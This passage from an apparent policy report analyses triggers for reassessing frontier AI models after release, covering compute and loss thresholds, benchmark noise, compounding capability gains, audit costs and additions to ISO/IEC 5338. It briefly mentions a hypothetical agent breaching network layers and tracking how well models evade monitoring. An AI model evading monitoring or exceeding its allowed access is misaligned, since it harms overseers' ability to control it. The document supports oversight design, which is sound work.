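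| Google DeepMind | A model reaches an alert threshold | No fixed number of days | Assess how close the danger is and plan a response |
| California, SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | At or before release | Publish a report, with risk summaries from large developers |
| California, SB 53 | Internal use by a large developer | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Send the state a summary of any risk assessment |
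| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Report it to the state |

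## What reassessment triggers would a lifecycle standard need?

A lifecycle standard would need several kinds of reassessment trigger, because no single signal detects every way a foundation model can become more capable. It would also need a fixed baseline, so that small changes trigger reassessment once they add up to a large one. Current rules and company policies contain most of the necessary parts, but many of their triggers lack a threshold or a deadline.

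### What makes a trigger usable

A usable trigger has five parts: an observable signal, a threshold, a responsible person or organisation, a deadline and a required action. For example, an auditor could check every part of a developer's rule that requires its head of risk to start a new cybersecurity assessment within ten working days if the model scores 15 points higher on an automated hacking test than at the last full assessment.

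Published triggers are often much vaguer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) tells organisations to reassess an AI agent after "any changes in its capabilities, tooling, or deployment context". Taken literally, that includes correcting a spelling mistake in a tool's description, so each organisation will have to set its own threshold. Stelling and colleagues quote a company policy that calls for repeating a risk assessment when, for example, "technology matures", and they scored the policy 10% on how it accounts for post-training enhancements.

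The action a threshold triggers affects whether a company will admit reaching it. Under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a threshold could mean very expensive safeguards or even a pause, and GovAI reports that the company saw this as an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. A trigger that requires only a reassessment gives a company less reason to dispute that the trigger has been met, because the company can decide about safeguards once it has the results.

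### Six kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Gains from any route, if testers use current methods | Everything that happens between dates, until the next one |
| Compute spent | Large training runs by the developer or a modifier | Tools, scaffolds, better elicitation and cheap fine-tuning |
| Score on a cheap test | Post-training, plus any scaffolds and token budgets that testers add to the test | Skills outside the test, and fine-tuned copies that testers don't have |
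| New affordance or wider access | New tools, higher token limits, fine-tuning services and the release of weights | Better use of existing tools, and changes to copies that others run |
| Incident or near miss | Gains from any route that have already caused visible trouble | Capabilities that nobody has misused, and harm that nobody has traced to the model |
| Outside discovery | Public scaffolds, published fine-tunes, better elicitation and surprising results from similar models | Anything that people keep private |

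### Dates

An outsider can easily check whether a company reassessed a model by a fixed date. But if assessments happen every six months, a change that appears at a random time goes unassessed for three months on average. A company can also weaken the rule by reusing outdated tests, or by scheduling the assessment just before a major update, so that the report is recent but describes the previous version.

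A false alarm leads to a full assessment that finds nothing new and can take a team about a month. Calendar dates therefore work best as a backup trigger that limits how old an assessment can become.

### Training compute and loss

A company can count training compute before it has a finished model to test, and a very large training run is hard to hide from its own accountants. But compute has become a weaker guide to capability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were among the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is the threshold in California's SB 53.

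backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes post-training. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* also attributes most progress to algorithms, perhaps 60% or 80% of it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.7×10^25 a year later and 2.8×10^24 after two years. A fixed compute threshold would soon miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

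Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that relying on a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face hack outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. It expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors' because it believes it trains more efficiently. Companies usually keep their training compute figures secret, though.

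These figures are for training new models. Compute is an even worse signal for a model already on the market, because a better scaffold can improve the model without any training, and copying skills from a stronger model takes little. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations improved it as much as about ten times the training compute would, for about 2.5% of the original cost. A compute trigger would also cause false alarms. A developer that trains a model heavily to refuse dangerous requests would have to reassess it, which makes safety work more expensive.

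Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Companies would agree not to train models below a given loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, but it doesn't reflect the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows.

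GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a combined capability scale as 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

Companies could also manipulate loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical, very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter. An auditor would notice that trick, but might struggle to tell whether a company had good reasons for changing how it splits text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues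 still support a limit on loss as one measure among several.

### Scores on a cheap test

A test score measures capability more directly than compute or loss does, but a company can easily manipulate it by training on similar questions or by continuing to use a scaffold that performs badly. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders test the model with questions the company hasn't seen. They expect this to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

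Every fixed test also has a ceiling, beyond which a trigger based on rising scores stops working. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of "at least" 16 hours. The statistical method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts results from different tests on a single scale, so it could help testers move to a harder test without losing the old baseline.

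Random variation causes most of the false alarms. Suppose an unchanged model solves 30% of the tasks in a test. If the developer makes 100 attempts each month and sets the alarm at 5 percentage points above a baseline measured the same way, chance alone will set it off about one month in five. With 1,000 attempts, the false alarm rate falls to less than one month in a hundred.

### New affordances and wider access

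When a developer adds a tool, raises a token limit or cuts its prices, it knows in advance and can assess the model before the change takes effect. The developer still has to decide which changes matter. Liu and colleagues' scoring system could provide a threshold, although they don't use it as one. They score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as whether it can carry out transactions or only read, how many systems it can reach, whether it keeps long-term memory and whether people can undo its actions. A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the highest risk tier, so low scores elsewhere can't offset a serious risk.

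A standard could require reassessment whenever a change raises any of these scores. Correcting a tool's description would raise none of them, but connecting a read-only assistant to a payment system would raise several. A company could avoid the trigger by splitting one powerful tool into several that each look harmless, so the standard would have to require scoring the tools together. A false alarm requires relatively little extra testing, but it delays a product, and the delays would be noticeable for a developer that adds tools every week.

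### Incidents and outside discoveries

An incident is strong evidence that an assessment was wrong, but it comes late. A better threshold than the amount of harm would be whether the model did something that its last assessors had concluded it couldn't do. If an agent gets through two layers of a company's network before someone stops it, and the assessors had concluded that it couldn't get through one, the near miss should trigger a reassessment. Companies can avoid this trigger by defining incidents narrowly or by not looking for them. False alarms add little work because a responsible company would investigate such events anyway.

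In the example of the invented model Alder, the developer would have learned about the student's scaffold and the university's finding only from outside reports. A surprising result from a competitor's model with similar test scores should also count as a trigger, because the developer's own model may have the same untested ability. False alarms are common with these triggers, since researchers constantly publish new scaffolds and techniques. The developer can limit the work by trying to reproduce an important claim with a quick test before starting a full assessment.

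A company can also discourage outsiders from testing its models. Of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied, six had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or use by competitors in ways that could discourage independent evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith. A standard can't provide that protection, but it could require companies to publish an address for reports and answer them by a deadline.

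### Adding up small changes

Anthropic's old threshold for a full assessment was a fourfold increase in effective compute. Suppose a standard applied the same figure to the total effect of enhancements, measured by compute-equivalent gain. After one full assessment, a developer makes three changes to the model.

| Change | Gain over the previous version | Gain since the last full assessment, if gains multiply |
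|---|---|---|
| Post-training update | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| New tool | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Better scaffold | 1.5 | 4.3 |

If the developer compares each version only with the one before it, no change comes close to the threshold. Compared with the last full assessment, the third change crosses it:

1.8 × 1.6 × 1.5 = 4.32

Eight updates worth 1.2 each would have almost exactly the same effect. The baseline should therefore be the last full assessment, and a light test between full assessments should not reset it.

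The gains may not multiply, however. If all three changes fix the same weakness, the total could stay close to 1.8. Gains on different tasks don't combine either, so a 1.8-fold gain in coding and a 1.6-fold gain in biology don't make a 2.9-fold gain in either one. The total can also exceed 4.3 if the scaffold is useful mainly because the model has the new tool.

Davidson and colleagues collected results that show how much this depends on the task. In one case, researchers fine-tuned a model on cleaned scientific papers. When they also took the most common of several answers from the model, the gain rose from about 5 to more than 6 in science, but from more than 67 to more than 2,000 in maths. Most of these figures are lower bounds, so they give only a rough idea of how the techniques combine.

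Model size also matters. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses training methods that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A developer therefore can't safely use a gain measured on a small model in its calculations for a larger one.

Multiplying the gains is still a good way to decide when to test. When the running total reaches the threshold, the developer should test the current model with all the changes together. If the combined gain is only 2.5, the developer can use that figure as the new running total, while keeping the last full assessment as the baseline. It should keep a separate total for each dangerous subject, such as biology or hacking. Because some combinations may produce larger gains than multiplication predicts, it also needs a deadline for testing the changes together, even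 if the total is still below the threshold.

### What evaluations cost

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate the price of outside audits at four levels of assurance, but they describe the figures as loose and very uncertain.

| Kind of audit | Time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: auditors rely largely on what the company tells them | Several weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
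| Moderate: auditors gather most of the evidence themselves | Several months | $1 million or more |
| High or very high: auditors have continuous access and use specialised technical checks | Several years | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues think the third level is at least very difficult today and the fourth is not yet feasible. Automation might lower the prices, but they expect auditors may then spend more on computing power as the stakes rise.

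Automated tests cost much less. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, an attempt with the largest token budget cost about $10, so 1,000 attempts would cost about $10,000. Running 1,000 attempts every month would cost $108,000 a year more than running 100. But in the earlier example, the smaller test would produce two or three false alarms a year. If each one led to a basic audit, the audits would cost at least $600,000 a year, so the larger test would be cheaper overall.

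Some tests are too expensive to run every month. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes a threat simulation for biological weapons in which novices attempt a simulated version of the main steps, some with the model's help and some without. Testers then compare how often each group succeeds. This measures danger more directly than exam questions do, but testers have to recruit and supervise people each time.

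Cost also affects who can reasonably carry out an assessment. The $14,000 fine-tune in the earlier example cost less than a twentieth as much as the cheapest outside audit, so requiring a full audit would probably prevent most small modifications.

### Published proposals for reassessment

Tiered retesting, as in Abraham and Bucknall's triggers for hosted models, reserves resource-intensive work for the changes that most need it. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the frequency of each check to how fast its subject changes. Automated monitoring would cover a hosted model's behaviour, each release or serious incident would prompt a review, and auditors would examine governance and security once or twice a year.

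Tiered retesting can miss new capabilities because the full assessment happens only if a screening test triggers it. If the screening test has no tasks involving factory software, it will not detect that the model has become good at attacking such software. A fixed date for the next full assessment limits how long that ability can go undetected.

A company can also state when its risk argument expires. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to list the conditions they depend on and lapse automatically when a condition no longer holds. Alder's developer might have written that its cybersecurity assessment held only while all of these were true:

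- Alder had no tool for running code.
- No customer could use more than 10 million tokens in a session.
- No public scaffold raised Alder's success on the long software tasks above 40%.
- The assessment was less than six months old.

The code-running tool would have settled this argument in May. With expiry, the approval ends by default if nobody acts. Aviation already has a version of this idea. An organisation must apply to amend its certificate if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

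The main objection is that a company can't easily withdraw a product that millions of people use on the day its risk argument lapses, so it has a strong incentive to write loose conditions. A short grace period would help by giving the company time to remove the product or finish a new assessment. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no consensus on how much a model's capabilities must change before it needs a new certificate.

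Continuous evaluation is the fastest option. An audit can become misleading within days or weeks, while automated tests could run on a hosted model every night. But these tests only cover tasks someone has already thought of, so they are poor at finding unexpected capabilities.

Outsiders also need to know which model they are testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that hosts models, labels each version with a code calculated from its contents. An evaluator can later use the code to check that the model has not changed. None of the other hosts or developers in the study offered an equivalent.

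Tests of individual models can miss knowledge that a company has gained but not yet used in a product. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that accepts a limit on pretraining could keep discovering better algorithms, then use them all at once when the limit is lifted. Brundage and colleagues add that a model can cause harm even if the company uses it only internally. They therefore recommend auditing the company as a whole, including its computing hardware, security and decision-making.

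Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, supports this approach. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law that would include risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. Kaplan would also track how capable fully trained models are and how well they can evade monitoring.

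Company-level oversight depends heavily on the developer's cooperation, and better access doesn't always make the evidence clear. METR found that much of the redacted evidence in its assessment of Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Evaluators inside Alder's developer would also learn nothing directly about a fine-tune on somebody else's computer. Company-level oversight is the best of these proposals for discovering what a developer may release next, but the standard would still need other triggers for what outsiders do with the developer's existing models.

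### Where the triggers would enter ISO/IEC 5338

All six triggers could use processes that ISO/IEC 5338 already contains.

| Trigger | Process | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Risk management | A maximum interval, and a duty to test with current methods |
| Compute spent | Configuration management | A running total since the last full assessment |
| Score on a cheap test | Continuous validation | An upper alarm as well as a lower one |
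| New affordance or wider access | Configuration management and transition | A record of tools, token limits and access, with a check before the developer expands any of them |
| Incident or near miss | Operation | A duty to report anything the last assessment had judged beyond the model |
| Outside discovery | Risk management | An address for reports, a regular search for published findings and a deadline for checking them |

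Most importantly, signals of growing capability should go to risk management rather than maintenance. Configuration management already records each version, so it is the natural place to keep a running total of small capability gains. It would also need to record public scaffolds and other changes that the developer didn't make.

The supply process could cover some of what the developer can't see. For example, a contract could require customers to report when they connect a hosted model to a new kind of tool. Company-level oversight fits better in ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard.

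### Should the standard contain the numbers?

ISO/IEC 5338 is still in its first edition three years after publication, so any threshold written into it might have to last at least that long. California adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations in September 2025, and by June 2026 Anthropic was recommending a tenth of that. Critics of detailed standards can reasonably argue that an international committee should state only the duty to reassess and leave thresholds to documents that change faster, such as the EU's code of practice.

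If the standard states only a general duty to reassess, companies will interpret it very differently. Lugo and Davis found this problem in US military procurement, where the rules for AI were scattered across supplementary documents rather than included in the documents officials work from. Officials had to rely on inconsistent local interpretations. A company that follows 5338 could similarly say that it reassesses its models "when appropriate" and leave an auditor with nothing to check.

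The standard could avoid both problems by specifying the structure of the triggers and leaving out most of the numbers. Its requirement might read: "Before release, the organisation shall define at least one trigger of each kind, with a signal, a threshold, a responsible person, a deadline and an action. It shall measure changes from the last full assessment." None of that depends on how efficient training currently is. The standard could also set a maximum interval between assessments, although even six months may prove too long if progress keeps accelerating.

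A companion document could then recommend thresholds and update them every few months. A company could choose different ones, but it would have to explain why before releasing the model. If it later changed a threshold, the old one would still apply to earlier events, so the company could not escape an assessment by changing a threshold its model had already crossed.
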